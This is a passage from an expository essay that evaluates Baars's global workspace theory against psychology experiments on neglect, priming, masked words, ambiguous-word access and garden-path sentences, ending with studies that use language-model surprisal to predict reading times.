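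The best evidence for a damaged spatial framework comes from a 1978 study by Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti. They asked two patients with neglect to imagine standing in Milan's cathedral square, which both knew well, and describe it. The patients mostly left out the buildings on the left. When they imagined facing the other way, they described many of those buildings and left out the ones they had just mentioned. The patients still knew the buildings, but could not use that knowledge for the left side of the imagined scene.

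This result does not rule out the main alternative, that neglect is a disorder of attention, because people may also have to direct attention across an imagined scene. On that view, the left side fails to reach consciousness because attention does not select it, and the map may be intact. Neglect can also follow damage outside the parietal cortex, and many people who have it never disown a limb, so one lost context probably does not explain all the symptoms. Failing to notice a loss is not a reliable sign of damage to a context either, since some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex, which Baars would count as a content system, insist that they can see.

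## Priming: how an earlier event shapes a later experience

Baars recommends priming as a test for contexts. After a conscious event, the prime, people respond faster to related events, perceive them more easily when they are faint or ambiguous, recall them more readily, and are more likely to speak or act in related ways. In Baars's example, a reader takes "book" to mean something with pages after reading "volume", but to mean what the police do to a suspect after reading "arrest".

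Psychologists call priming "unconscious" either because the prime was conscious and then faded or because it was never conscious. Kihlstrom (2018), in *Unconscious Cognition*, uses "implicit memory" for the influence of a past event that a person doesn't consciously recollect, and "implicit perception" for the influence of a present or very recent event that she doesn't consciously perceive. Baars is mainly concerned with faded primes. The reader consciously saw "arrest", but she is no longer thinking about it when she understands "book". Most of the controversy is about primes that people never consciously see.

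### Primes that people see

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed twelve high school students two strings of letters, one above the other. The students pressed one key if both strings were words and another if they were not. Some pairs were common associates, such as "bread" and "butter". The experimenters shuffled the same words to make unrelated pairs, such as "bread" and "doctor". The students took an average of 855 milliseconds to accept the associated pairs and 940 to accept the unrelated ones. Because both sets contained the same words, the 85-millisecond difference must have come from the relation between the words in each pair. Eleven of the twelve students showed an effect of more than 30 milliseconds. In a second experiment, twelve other students judged whether the two strings were of the same type, both words or both non-words, and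 the difference was 117 milliseconds.

Both words stayed on the screen until the student responded, so neither had faded. The experiment shows that a related word helps, but not that it still helps after leaving consciousness.

In an experiment published in 1977, James Neely showed people a prime, such as "body", and then asked them to decide whether a second string of letters, the target, was a word. The target appeared between a quarter of a second and two seconds after the prime first appeared. Neely told people that the target would usually be a kind of bird after "bird" and part of a building after "body". On a few trials he broke these rules. He compared the response times with those after a row of Xs, which gave no hint about the target.

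| Prime and target | Related in meaning | Expected | Short interval | Long interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird, robin | yes | yes | faster | faster |
| body, door | no | yes | no clear change | faster |
| body, heart | yes | no | faster | slower |
| bird, arm | no | no | no clear change | slower |

The most informative pair is "body" and "heart". At the short interval, "body" helped people recognise "heart" even though they had no reason to expect it, but at the long interval it slowed them down. Neely concluded that priming has two sources. One is a fast, automatic effect of seeing a word, which makes related words easier to process without making others harder. The other is an expectation, which takes longer to form and slows people down when it is wrong, but can link things unrelated in meaning.

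Neither source neatly fits Baars's definition of a context. A quarter of a second after "body" appears, a person may still be conscious of it. Two seconds later, she may be deliberately thinking of doors and windows. We have to look at longer delays, or at people who can't remember the prime, to be certain that it has faded from consciousness.

Kihlstrom describes patients who cannot remember words they have just studied, because of damage to the inner part of both temporal lobes, including the hippocampus. When they have to complete a word from its first few letters, they still show normal priming from the studied words. They also show priming when they freely associate or name members of a category, so the effect is not limited to spelling. They can't be deliberately recalling the words, so the earlier experience must influence them in some other way.

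The influence can also last a long time in people with healthy memories. In 1982, Endel Tulving, Daniel Schacter and Heather Stark asked people to study a list of uncommon words and later to fill in fragments such as "_ss_ss__", for "assassin". After a week, people recognised far fewer of the studied words, but having studied them still helped almost as much in completing the fragments. The trace of "assassin" was presumably only a potential context until the fragment brought it into use.

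### A faster answer or a different experience

Baars says that contexts shape experience, so evidence of lasting influence is only part of what he needs. Response times alone can't establish that experience has changed. Meyer and Schvaneveldt point out that a person can decide that a string of letters is a word without retrieving its meaning. Perhaps memory stores associated words close together, so that the search for "butter" is shorter after finding "bread". Someone could find "butter" 85 milliseconds sooner without experiencing it any differently.

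Part of the effect may also arise after people have recognised the target. The University at Albany's *James H. Neely* page describes a later version of Neely's theory that adds a third source of priming, a check backwards from the target to the prime. A made-up string such as "marb" isn't related to anything, so if the target seems related to the prime, it is probably a word. People can use this clue to decide whether the target is a word. It doesn't help them read the target aloud, and Neely holds that they don't use it for that.

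Researchers disagree about how much of the effect such biases explain. The experiments in *Processing Facilitation in a Lexical Decision Task* indicated that related primes improve the ability to tell words from non-words and also make people readier to answer "word". Simple accounts based on bias alone did not explain the results. *A double prime test of spreading activation in semantic priming* defends the more radical view that primes bias decisions without activating related words in memory. Its 94 participants saw two primes and then a target, and chose which of two similar words the target was. If the choice was between "war" and "wax", for example, the primes might be "soldier" and "candle", or two unrelated words. The related primes gave no advantage, although one of them was always related to the correct answer.

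This result is weaker evidence against activation than it may seem. "Soldier" should activate "war" as much as "candle" activates "wax". If people choose whichever alternative is more active, increasing the activation of both equally should have little effect on their choice.

Priming is better evidence for Baars's claim when it changes *what* people experience. In the fragment task, priming partly determines which word comes to mind, and this is one of the things he means by "shapes". Baars also cites Dimitri Uznadze's finding that people may judge a ball heavier or lighter depending on the weight of a ball they handled earlier. The ball probably feels different to them, though they might instead have changed their standard for calling something heavy. The two readings of "book" are a clearer change in content, but Baars offers them as a demonstration, without measurements of how people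 understood the word.

### Primes that people never see

Experimenters usually mask a prime to stop people from seeing it. They show a word for a few hundredths of a second and then put a pattern, such as a jumble of letters, in the same place. Many people then say they saw only the pattern, though they might have been able to read the word if the screen had gone blank instead.

Anthony Marcel published the best-known early experiments in 1983. He presented a word to one eye and a masking pattern to the other, so that any interference had to occur after the brain had begun to combine signals from the two eyes. For each person, he shortened the interval between word and pattern until the person was right less than 60 per cent of the time about whether a word had appeared, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Masked words still sped up decisions about related words that followed. When Marcel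 repeated the masked word several times before the related word, the priming increased, but people became no better at detecting the masked word.

Daniel Holender reviewed this research in 1986 and concluded that it provided little or no evidence that people had grasped the meaning of words they could not consciously identify. *Unconscious processes* notes that other reviewers considered the same findings overwhelming evidence for perception without awareness. Much of the disagreement was about how well the experimenters had tested awareness. Some had set the threshold with only a few trials. People's eyes might also have been adapted to a different level of light in the main experiment than in the threshold test, making the masked words easier to see in the main experiment.

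A short test can easily miss a person's awareness of a masked word. Suppose she can detect the word well enough to be right 60 per cent of the time. In a test of 20 trials, an experimenter who uses the usual 5 per cent standard needs at least 15 correct answers to conclude that she is doing better than chance. She will reach 15 only about one time in eight, and otherwise the experimenter will find "no significant awareness" in someone who has some. With 400 trials, the same test would detect her ability almost every time. Failing to find awareness is therefore strong evidence that there was none only if the test would probably have detected it. Even a long test can mislead if the person sees nothing on most trials and stops trying.

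A good score can mislead in the opposite direction. Dienes and Seth, in *Consciousness*, distinguish objective tests, in which people report what was on the screen, from subjective tests, in which they report whether they saw it or were guessing. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can say whether a shape is an X or an O while insisting that they see nothing, so their high scores on an objective test do not show that they are conscious of the shape. But experimenters who rely on what people say may count someone as unaware because she calls a faint glimpse a guess.

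Dienes and Seth argue that the right measure depends on one's theory of consciousness. For a global workspace theory, a natural measure is whether the person can use the information flexibly, because broadcasting makes it available to many systems. This favours the kind of test Jacoby and Kelley proposed, in which people have to avoid a certain answer.

Debner and Jacoby (1994), in *Unconscious Perception*, turned that idea into a calculation. They briefly showed people a word and then gave them the start of a word to complete. This method, the process-dissociation procedure, compares how often people give the flashed word when they are trying to use it with how often they give it when they are trying to avoid it. Let C be the probability that a person consciously perceives the word, and U the probability that it comes to mind through unconscious perception. Then:

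Success when trying to use the word = C + U(1 − C)

Failure when trying to avoid it = U(1 − C)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C. If people produce the flashed word 60 per cent of the time when trying to use it and 30 per cent when trying to avoid it, C is 0.3 and U is 0.3 divided by 0.7, or about 0.43. The experimenter must also allow for how often people would have produced that word if it had not been flashed.

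In Debner and Jacoby's first experiment, shorter exposures reduced both the conscious and the unconscious contribution. In three others, distracting people with a second task reduced only the conscious contribution. That difference is hard to explain if the supposed unconscious perception is just weak conscious perception that the test missed. But the calculation assumes that the two contributions are independent, and the estimates may be wrong if they are not.

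In *Activation by Marginally Perceptible ("Subliminal") Stimuli*, Greenwald, Klinger and Schuh (1995) measured how well people could identify masked words and how much priming the words produced, in 20 experiments with a total of 2,026 participants. They fitted a line relating the two measures and estimated how much priming remained where the line reached zero identification. A positive amount suggests priming without awareness. This method doesn't require finding a group of people with no awareness at all. However, identification scores are partly luck, and this noise makes the line too flat. The line can then show some priming at zero identification even when perfect measurements would show none.

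Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported an influential experiment in 1998. People pressed one key if a number was larger than five and another if it was smaller. Before each number, another number appeared for 43 milliseconds between two masks. People responded about 24 milliseconds faster when the hidden number was on the same side of five as the visible one. In separate tests, they could not reliably say whether a hidden number had appeared, or distinguish one from a meaningless string. Recordings of brain activity indicated that people had begun to prepare the hand they would have used to respond to the hidden number.

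The last finding explains the effect without assuming that the visible number looked different. A hidden nine slightly prepares the hand used to answer "larger," which delays the response if the visible number is four. Critics also suggested that people had merely learned to connect each number with a key. Lionel Naccache and Dehaene responded by testing hidden numbers that never appeared as visible targets. Those numbers still influenced responses, though less strongly, so learned connections could not explain the whole effect.

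Masked priming seems to be real, but it is too brief to explain most of the effects Baars attributes to contexts. In 1996, Greenwald, Sean Draine and Richard Abrams found that a masked word influenced judgements only if the target followed within about a tenth of a second, and that it had no detectable effect on the next trial. By contrast, Baars holds that conscious priming can last at least as long as a conversation.

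### The "cold dog" prediction

Baars used masked words to make a prediction, without taking sides on whether they are unconscious. "Hot dog" is a familiar compound, so a specialised processor could recognise it without the workspace, and a masked "hot dog" should speed up decisions about "sausage". "Cold dog" is new to most people. Making sense of it requires several processors to share information, and in his theory that requires consciousness. A masked "cold dog" should therefore not help people recognise "husky".

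A better test would use a phrase whose meaning differs from that of either word, because "dog" alone might prime "husky". Baars cites one supporting report, by Greenwald and Liu in 1985, which used such phrases. In "enemy loses", for example, both words are unpleasant but the phrase describes something good. When the phrases were masked, their effects matched the meanings of the separate words and not the combined meaning.

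Abrams and Greenwald later found a case in which even a single masked word did not act as a whole. After people had repeatedly classified the visible words "smut" and "bile" as unpleasant, a masked "smile" acted as if it were unpleasant too, apparently because it contained fragments of those two words. If this is typical, some apparent priming by the meaning of a masked word is really priming by familiar groups of letters, and people are even less likely to combine the meanings of two new masked words.

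In 2012, Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues reported the opposite. They used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing bright patterns shown to one eye keep a steady image shown to the other out of awareness, often for a second or more. Strange expressions such as "I ironed coffee" became visible sooner than sensible ones such as "I ironed clothes". In other experiments, hidden subtractions such as "9 − 3 − 4" helped people name the answer. If these results are right, people can combine several words or numbers without being conscious of them.

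But the time a sentence takes to become visible is an awkward measure of unconscious processing, because people may glimpse part of the sentence before they respond, and a strange word may then catch their attention. In 2018, Hugh Rabagliati, Alexander Robertson and David Carmel reported a series of experiments with hidden sentences, including attempts to repeat the original study. They found no evidence that people understood the hidden sentences.

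The arithmetic experiments have a different problem, which arises when researchers analyse only the participants who seem to have been unaware of the hidden material. As David Shanks explained in 2017, some people who score at chance on an awareness test were unlucky and would do better if they took it again, so the selected group is more aware than its scores suggest. Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the original arithmetic data in 2018 and found the evidence less convincing than the first report implied.

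Brain recordings have also given mixed results. In 2014, Simon van Gaal and colleagues masked pairs such as "not bad" and "very bad" before showing a visible noun such as "murder". The N400, an electrical brain response that is usually larger when a word does not fit its context, varied with the whole combination of words. They concluded that an unseen "not" could reverse the effect of an unseen adjective. But in 2019, Valeria Mongelli and colleagues, including van Gaal, showed either single words or short sentences, followed by a picture that did or did not fit. Both produced an N400 effect when the words were visible, but only the single words did when they were masked.

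The 2019 experiment is close to the comparison that Baars needs. The single-word results show that the masks did not block all analysis of meaning, so weak stimuli alone do not easily explain the missing sentence effect. But sentences are also longer and harder to take in than single words, so a fairer test would compare familiar and novel phrases of equal length. Kihlstrom notes that priming can occur with new material, especially when its parts are familiar, so novelty alone does not prevent it. On balance, the evidence favours Baars's prediction that people need consciousness to combine words in new ways, but the 2014 result is a reason for caution.

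It is less clear that contrary evidence would count against Baars's theory. He allows that masked material might enter the workspace so briefly that other processors react to it before the memory and speech systems can register it. A person could then do some limited novel processing on words she could not report, and a masked "cold dog" might help her recognise "husky" after all. Baars concedes that this possibility is hard to distinguish from analysis outside the workspace. Unless he rules it out, the "cold dog" experiment tests whether people can combine words they cannot report, but they might still be using the workspace to do so.

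## How one meaning of an ambiguous word is selected

The most common words tend to have the most meanings, but readers seldom notice more than one of them. Baars points out that even the final *s* in "books" can mark a plural or a verb, and with an apostrophe a possessive, yet people rarely hesitate over it. The sentence may lead people straight to the meaning that fits, or they may retrieve several meanings and lose all but one before they notice. People can't tell which happens by introspection, because they are aware of only one meaning in either case. Psychologists have therefore used priming to test whether the other meanings are retrieved too.

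In 1979, David Swinney asked people to listen to recorded sentences and follow their meaning. In one, a government building had been plagued with problems, and a man was not surprised to find several spiders, roaches and other bugs in the corner of his room. Just as the word "bugs" ended, a string of letters appeared on a screen, and the listener had to decide whether it was a word. The string might be "ant", which is related to insects, "spy", related to hidden microphones, or "sew", related to neither. *Hitting the Right Pitch*, a meta-analysis of research on sentence context, explains that faster recognition of a target word is a sign that the related meaning is active.

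People recognised both "ant" and "spy" faster than "sew". The result for "ant" proves little, because "spiders" and "roaches" could have primed it without "bugs". The result for "spy" is more informative, because the advantage disappeared when Swinney replaced "bugs" with "insects" and left the rest of the sentence alone. The advantage must therefore have come from the word "bugs". In a second experiment, he also tested people three syllables later, after somewhat less than a second. By then, they recognised only "ant" faster than "sew".

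This brief activation of several meanings, including ones that don't fit, is called multiple access. It happens even when one meaning is more common than the other. In 1981, William Onifer and Swinney used words with one common and one less common meaning. *Cross modal lexical decision* reports that both meanings primed related words immediately, whichever one the sentence favoured. After 1.5 seconds, only the fitting meaning did.

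Also in 1979, Michael Tanenhaus, James Leiman and Mark Seidenberg found that people access more than one meaning of a word even when grammar allows only one. After "They all", "rose" can only be a verb, but people who heard such a sentence were still quicker to read "flower" aloud if it appeared as soon as the sentence ended. This advantage was gone a fifth of a second later, so Swinney's later test probably came well after his listeners had settled on a meaning.

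The same researchers tried sentences that fit both meanings of a word, such as "John removed the organ", which could describe a surgeon or a man clearing out a church. Both meanings were active at first. After a fifth of a second, average response times were about what one would expect if listeners had kept only one meaning each time. People seem to choose a meaning even when the sentence favors neither, so something else must determine the choice.

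### Words that people can't see or aren't listening to

If people become conscious of only one meaning of an ambiguous word, a word that never reaches consciousness might keep all its meanings. Anthony Marcel tested this in 1980 by showing people three strings of letters, one after another. The second might be "palm" and the third "wrist", while the first was a word related to the hand, to the tree or to neither. When people could see "palm", it helped them recognise "wrist" only if the first word was related to hands. When a mask hid "palm", the word also helped if the first word was related to trees. Marcel concluded that people access every meaning of a word before they are conscious of it, and that context then determines which meaning becomes conscious.

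His result would fit Baars's theory very well, but there are reasons to doubt it. According to *Unconscious semantic processing of polysemous words is not automatic* (Rohaut, Alario and colleagues, 2016), the target in his experiment appeared 0.6 or 1.5 seconds after the start of the masked word, and 1.1 or 2 seconds after the start of the visible one. There was therefore generally more time for a visible word to lose one of its meanings before the target appeared. The effect of the masked words also lasted surprisingly long, given that Anthony Greenwald and colleagues later found masked priming only within about a tenth of a second.

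Rohaut and colleagues repeated the experiment in French with much shorter delays. Among their first 32 participants, masked words had no detectable effect. They then weakened the masks and tested 48 more people, and again found no effect overall. But when they divided these people by the hand they used to answer "word", those who used their right hand showed priming, and only for the meaning that fitted the first word. A third experiment, which also recorded brain activity, again found priming only with the right hand. The researchers concluded that a visible context can limit which meanings even a masked word activates.

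They had not predicted that the hand would matter, which makes the finding less convincing. The second experiment also could not separate the effects of the first two words. "Hand" is related to "wrist", so it could have primed "wrist" by itself. They checked for this in the first experiment and found no such priming when a masked word came between the two, but the first word stayed on the screen for only 200 milliseconds, compared with 700 in the second experiment. These experiments give little support to Marcel's claim that hidden words keep all their meanings, and only weak support to the opposite claim.

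MacKay kept the context out of awareness in a different way, by presenting "river" or "money" to the unattended ear. The word influenced which kind of bank people understood, which they showed by choosing the closer of two paraphrases. In *Aspects of the Theory of Comprehension, Memory and Attention* (1973), MacKay explained this by proposing that people superficially analyze the meaning and grammar of all the words they hear, but work out the deeper relations among words only in speech they attend to.

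According to Baars, ignored speech can leak into the understanding of an attended sentence when the sentence is ambiguous and the ignored word bears on the ambiguity. If so, the ignored word is a good candidate for a context, because it changes what people understand without their being aware of it. But a single word in an otherwise silent ear may briefly attract attention. In 1979, Stephen Newstead and Ian Dennis found that the influence disappeared when they put the ignored words inside sentences. And because people chose a paraphrase only after the sentence had ended, we can't tell from their choices whether the ignored word "river" kept the financial meaning of "bank" from becoming active or helped to eliminate it afterwards.

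### Three accounts of access

Psychologists disagree about that last point for visible and attended words too. On the exhaustive access account, a word activates all its familiar meanings regardless of the sentence, and context then selects one. On the selective access account, a sufficiently strong context allows only the fitting meaning to become active. Susan Duffy, Robin Morris and Keith Rayner proposed an intermediate account, called reordered access, in 1988. On this account, all the meanings become active, but more common meanings do so sooner, and the sentence can make the fitting one active earlier than it would otherwise be.

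| Account | Immediately after the word | When a sentence supports a word's rarer meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive access | All meanings are active, whatever the sentence | Reading may be slow if people must first reject the common meaning |
| Selective access | Only the fitting meaning is active if the context is strong | The word should cause no extra delay |
| Reordered access | All meanings are active, but context and frequency affect how soon | Reading is slow because both meanings become available at about the same time |

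Swinney's result for "spy" seems to refute selective access, but his method may have created the effect. When "spy" appears just after "bugs", a person may notice that the two words are related and so recover a meaning that the sentence had excluded. The experiments in *Context Can Constrain Lexical Access* (1986) indicated that context could limit the first activation to a single fitting sense. Tanenhaus and his colleagues' results are harder to attribute to the method, because their participants read the target aloud, and on Neely's account reading aloud does not involve checking back to the prime.

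Duffy, Morris and Rayner recorded people's eye movements as they read, without using targets. Some of the ambiguous words had two roughly equally common meanings, while others had one much more common meaning, such as "port", which more often means a harbour than a wine. When the preceding words were neutral, people looked longer at words with two common meanings than at matched unambiguous words, but they did not look longer at words like "port". When the preceding words supported the rarer meaning, the pattern reversed, and people slowed down at words like "port".

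Reordered access explains the reversal. In a neutral sentence, two equally common meanings of a word become available together and compete, while the harbour meaning of "port" becomes available well before the wine meaning and is easily selected. A sentence about dinner makes the wine meaning available sooner without delaying the harbour meaning, so the two become available together and the reader has to choose between them. This is a problem for selective access, which implies that a helpful context should make the word easier to read.

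A strong enough context might still remove the delay. George Kellas and colleagues reported evidence for this, but when Katherine Binder and Rayner used some of the same materials, they found a larger delay in strong contexts. They found this both when they tracked people's eye movements and when people pressed a key to see each new word.

Eye-movement studies give less decisive evidence about whether context changes access itself. In 1989, Rayner and Lyn Frazier proposed that meanings become available in order of frequency alone, and that the reader tries to fit each one into the sentence as it becomes available. On this view, people slow down at "port" because they try the "harbour" meaning first, find that it doesn't fit and have to wait for the "wine" meaning. Context would then affect only whether a meaning is accepted.

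Brain recordings give some reason to doubt that people finish looking up a word before they consult the sentence. *Words in context* reports that the electrical effects of relations between words and of the wider sentence have a similar time course, and that context can weaken the effects of the words themselves. This doesn't establish selective access, since an unwanted meaning can have a weaker effect without losing it entirely. On the present evidence, context probably influences how readily a meaning becomes active, but often can't stop a common one from becoming active.

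### How one encounter changes the next

The frequency of a meaning is a product of experience, and Jennifer Rodd and colleagues have found that a single recent experience can change which meaning people think of. *An integrated framework for the learning, recognition and interpretation of words* describes their method with the example "The farmer moved the sheep into the pen", which supports the less common meaning of "pen". Later, people are given the word alone and say what it brings to mind. Someone who has heard the sentence is more likely to answer "pig", and less likely to answer "ink", than someone who has not.

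In *Retuning of Lexical-Semantic Representations*, one encounter with the rarer meaning still had an effect after 20 to 30 minutes in all three experiments. Three encounters had a larger effect than one only if they were spaced out. In a 2016 study by Rodd and colleagues, which included 1,800 people who heard the words in a radio programme, the effect was detectable up to 40 minutes later but declined steeply over that time. Sleep seems to protect it. In 2019, Gareth Gaskell, Scott Cairney and Rodd found stronger priming after 24 hours in people who had heard the sentences in the evening than in those who had heard them in the morning.

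The effect also carries over between speech and print. *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities* found no significant loss when people heard a word and later read it, or the reverse. The change therefore probably involves the word's meaning, not just a memory of how it sounded or looked.

Rodd's results are some of the best evidence that an event can keep influencing interpretation long after it has left consciousness, but they are weaker evidence that the influence is unconscious. In the *Retuning* experiments, priming did not differ significantly between people who realised what the researchers were testing and people who did not. But someone who doesn't know the purpose may still remember the farmer when she hears "pen", and that memory would be a conscious reason for her answer.

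Researchers are still working out why one encounter has this effect. One possibility is that people learn most when something surprises them, which would fit Baars's view that violated expectations lead people to revise their contexts. The 2026 paper *No Effects of Predictability on Word-Meaning Priming and Incidental Memory* counts against a simple version of this idea. It is not strong evidence against Baars's view, because an unexpected word in a sensible sentence is much less surprising than a missing library book.

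### Selecting a meaning or shaping it

If exhaustive access is correct, "bugs" activates all its meanings, and the mention of spiders and roaches affects only which one stays active. Context might then seem only to select among existing meanings rather than shape the experience.

For Baars, a context shapes experience if it brings about one conscious content rather than another, so selecting between meanings that are already active is enough. If the listener would have thought of microphones in a different sentence, the context has made a large difference to what she experiences. Exhaustive access, which activates both the insect and microphone meanings, also broadly fits his description of unconscious processors as relatively isolated and able to contradict one another.

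Selective and reordered access would not refute Baars's theory either, because it allows some contexts to act before content reaches the workspace. The theory is therefore compatible with all three accounts, so evidence for any one of them does not specifically support it. A theory in which meanings compete without a global workspace could explain the same response times.

Baars cites Swinney's experiment as an example of a priming task that can detect which context is dominant. But the results imply that an experimenter using such a task would have to wait until listeners had selected a meaning. If she tested them immediately after they heard "bugs", she would find both "ant" and "spy" easier to recognise, and could wrongly infer that they were expecting to hear about spies.

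The sentence also may not act as an unconscious context at all. A person who hears "bugs" may still be consciously thinking about the spiders she heard of a moment before. The grammar of "They all rose" is a better example of an unconscious context. Few listeners consciously reason that a verb must come next, yet the noun meaning of "rose" soon disappears.

Baars's theory requires that the selection happen before people become conscious of the word's meaning, or at least that they never be conscious of both meanings together. Priming shows which meanings are active but not which are conscious, so the response times can't rule out a brief awareness of both. Interviews by Rohaut and colleagues offer some indirect support for the theory. After their second experiment, 47 of the 48 participants said they had noticed relations between the words. None volunteered that the second word regularly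 had two meanings, although it had been visible in one of the two sessions, and only eight mentioned any ambiguous words. But participants gave these answers after 640 trials, by which time they could have forgotten being briefly aware of both meanings.

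## Garden-path sentences and commitment to a wrong parse

Readers seldom notice that a word has several meanings, because they usually settle on the right one. In a garden-path sentence, they settle on the wrong grammatical structure, or parse, and a later word rules it out. Baars's example, from a 1982 paper by Robert Milne, is "The ship sailed past the harbor sank." Most people get stuck at the last word and suspect a misprint, but the sentence is grammatical.

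### Where the sentence goes wrong

After "The ship", a reader expects to learn what the ship did, and "sailed" seems to be the answer. The word could be a past tense, meaning that the ship did the sailing, or a participle, as in "a ship sailed by a good crew", meaning that somebody else sailed it. Readers generally take it as the past tense and make it the main verb, with "past the harbor" describing where the ship went. This reading would be correct if the sentence ended at "harbor".

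The next word, "sank", needs a subject, but the reader has already made "the ship" the subject of "sailed". The nearest noun, "the harbor", makes a poor subject because harbors don't sink. Baars describes readers trying far-fetched repairs, such as "The ship sailed past and the harbor sank." To understand the sentence, they have to go back and read "sailed" as a participle, so that "sailed past the harbor" identifies the ship and "the ship" can be the subject of "sank". Linguists call this kind of description a reduced relative clause because it leaves out "that was". "The plane flown past the harbor crashed" has the same structure but is much easier to understand because "flown" can't be a past tense.

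Baars says that readers of the ship sentence are "fixated by the wrong syntactic context". This context is the assumption that the first verb will be the main verb, unless meaning or grammar indicates otherwise. Readers commit to this assumption before they have all the evidence, and may then be unable to give it up.

That assumption explains the ship sentence, but not every example on Baars's list. In "The granite rocks by the seashore with the waves", the first verb *is* the main verb, and people misread the sentence because they take "rocks" to be a noun. Baars would need a different context to explain this mistake, and it is too easy to invent a new context for each mistake.

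He also claims that a story can free the reader from the wrong parse. In the story, part of Napoleon's fleet tries to run the English blockade of a harbour. Two ships head straight for the harbour, while a third tries to sail past it to draw enemy fire. The story ends with the problem sentence, which is now supposed to make sense.

Baars did not measure how much the story helps, and having already puzzled over the sentence once may help his readers just as much. The story also mentions a ship trying to sail past the harbor, which if anything supports the wrong parse. The presence of three ships is probably more helpful. Stephen Crain and Mark Steedman argued in 1985 that people readily treat words as a description when they need one to tell which thing the speaker means. With three ships in the story, readers need "sailed past the harbor" to tell which ship is meant. In Olson's experiment,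 the child likewise said "round" only when some of the other blocks had different shapes.

Experimental evidence supports this idea. In 1993, Michael Spivey-Knowlton, John Trueswell and Michael Tanenhaus found that people had less difficulty with sentences beginning "The actress selected by the director" after a story with two actresses than after a story with one. But "by" is an early hint that somebody else did the selecting, and the ship sentence has no such hint.

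### A rule about structure or many clues at once

Lyn Frazier and Keith Rayner explained garden paths by proposing that readers first build the simplest structure the grammar allows and, if they can, add each new word to the phrase or clause they are already working on. In their view, readers consult meaning and the wider situation only afterwards, to check the result. A main verb requires less structure than a relative clause, so readers of the ship sentence try the main-verb reading first.

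In 1982, Frazier and Rayner recorded people's eye movements as they read sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him". Readers looked longer at the part that ruled out the first parse, and often looked back, so they must have chosen a parse before the end of the sentence. However, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) point out in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* that virtually every theory predicts the initial mistake. On constraint-based accounts, for example, people weigh many clues at once, such as how often a verb takes an object and whether there is a comma.

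The two accounts make different predictions when meaning counts against the simpler structure. Evidence can't examine anything, so readers who use meaning immediately should be able to avoid the wrong parse in "The evidence examined by the lawyer turned out to be unreliable". Fernanda Ferreira and Charles Clifton reported in 1986 that readers still had difficulty with such sentences. Trueswell, Tanenhaus and Susan Garnsey objected that some of the nouns in that study didn't clearly rule out the simpler structure. For instance, a sentence that begins "The car towed" could still be about a car towing something. Using better materials, they found in 1994 that readers had little or no difficulty when the noun could not plausibly perform the action.

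In a 1995 study, Tanenhaus and colleagues extended the argument to what people can see. Participants heard instructions such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box" while a camera followed their eyes. When there was just one apple, which was on a towel, they often looked at a second, empty towel, as if they were supposed to put the apple there. When there were two apples and only one was on a towel, "on the towel" identified which apple to move, and participants rarely looked at the empty towel.

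These results count against the idea that adults always apply a structural rule before considering anything else. A defender of the rule can reply that people apply it first but reject the result too quickly for the experiment to detect. The same difficulty arises with ambiguous words, where quick selection can look like selective access.

The apples were in plain view, like the blocks in Olson's experiment, so people may have been conscious of them. But it is less likely that anyone consciously reasoned that, with two apples present, the next phrase would have to distinguish between them.

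### Surprisal

A third account, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, requires neither a structural rule nor a separate process of repair. On this account, a word is hard to process to the extent that it is improbable given the words before it. The measure of this is surprisal:

Surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits.

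Suppose a reader who has reached "The ship sailed past the harbor" gives the main-verb parse a probability of 63/64 and the reduced relative 1/64. "Sank" can't come next on the main-verb parse. On the reduced-relative parse, the reader expects a verb, and the probability that it will be "sank" is, say, 1/16. The overall probability of "sank" is then 1/64 × 1/16, or 1/1,024, a surprisal of 10 bits. In "The ship that was sailed past the harbor sank", the structure is clear from the start, so the probability of "sank" is 1/16 and its surprisal is 4 bits.

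The difference of 6 bits is the extra difficulty the garden path causes. It depends only on the probability the reader had given the correct parse, which here was 1/64, or one half multiplied by itself six times. In this theory, the reader considers many parses at once, and "sank" shifts her belief from one to another, rather than making her repair a single parse she had committed to.

The theory is attractive because predictable words are easier to read in ordinary sentences too, so one principle might explain both ordinary reading and garden paths. It also predicts that an extra bit of surprisal will add the same amount of reading time in a garden path as in an ordinary sentence.

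### How much of the slowing surprisal explains

To test that prediction, researchers need to estimate each word's probability. They can do this with a language model, a computer system trained to predict the next word in a text. These studies use the model only for those estimates.

In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) had 2,000 people read sentences one word at a time, pressing a key to reveal each word. One sentence began "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", which has the same structure as the ship sentence, and its control began "The girl who was fed the lamb". The researchers took word probabilities from two models, a small version of GPT-2 and an older kind of network trained on Wikipedia, and used 40 ordinary sentences to work out how much reading time each bit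 of surprisal added. With GPT-2, an extra bit on one word slowed reading of the next by about 1.1 milliseconds, so the 6 bits in the invented example would add about 7 milliseconds.

In sentences like the one about the girl, people slowed down by an average of 202 milliseconds on the word after "remained", compared with the control. The two models predicted 6.6 and 7.1 milliseconds. At GPT-2's rate of slowing per bit, the disambiguating word would have to be about 180 bits more surprising to account for the whole delay, or less probable by a factor of more than 10^48.

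The models also failed to predict which constructions would be hardest. Sentences like "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" slowed readers by 150 milliseconds, and those like "The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm" by 64, but the models predicted similar effects for all three constructions. Plain grammatical errors, such as "the doctors stops", added only 57 milliseconds, possibly because readers dismissed them as misprints, whereas a garden-path sentence has a correct parse to find. These comparisons suggest that much of the garden-path delay comes from finding another parse, not from the word's improbability.

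A defender of surprisal could say that these models measured people's expectations poorly. Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection in *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* by using 409 sets of probability estimates from models of several kinds. They also recorded the eye movements of 368 people, who could see the whole sentence and reread it. The table gives the average increases across three kinds of garden path, compared with matched clear sentences. The critical word is the one that rules out the first parse.

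| Measure | Where | Observed increase | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time before moving forward | critical word | 17 ms | 12 ms |
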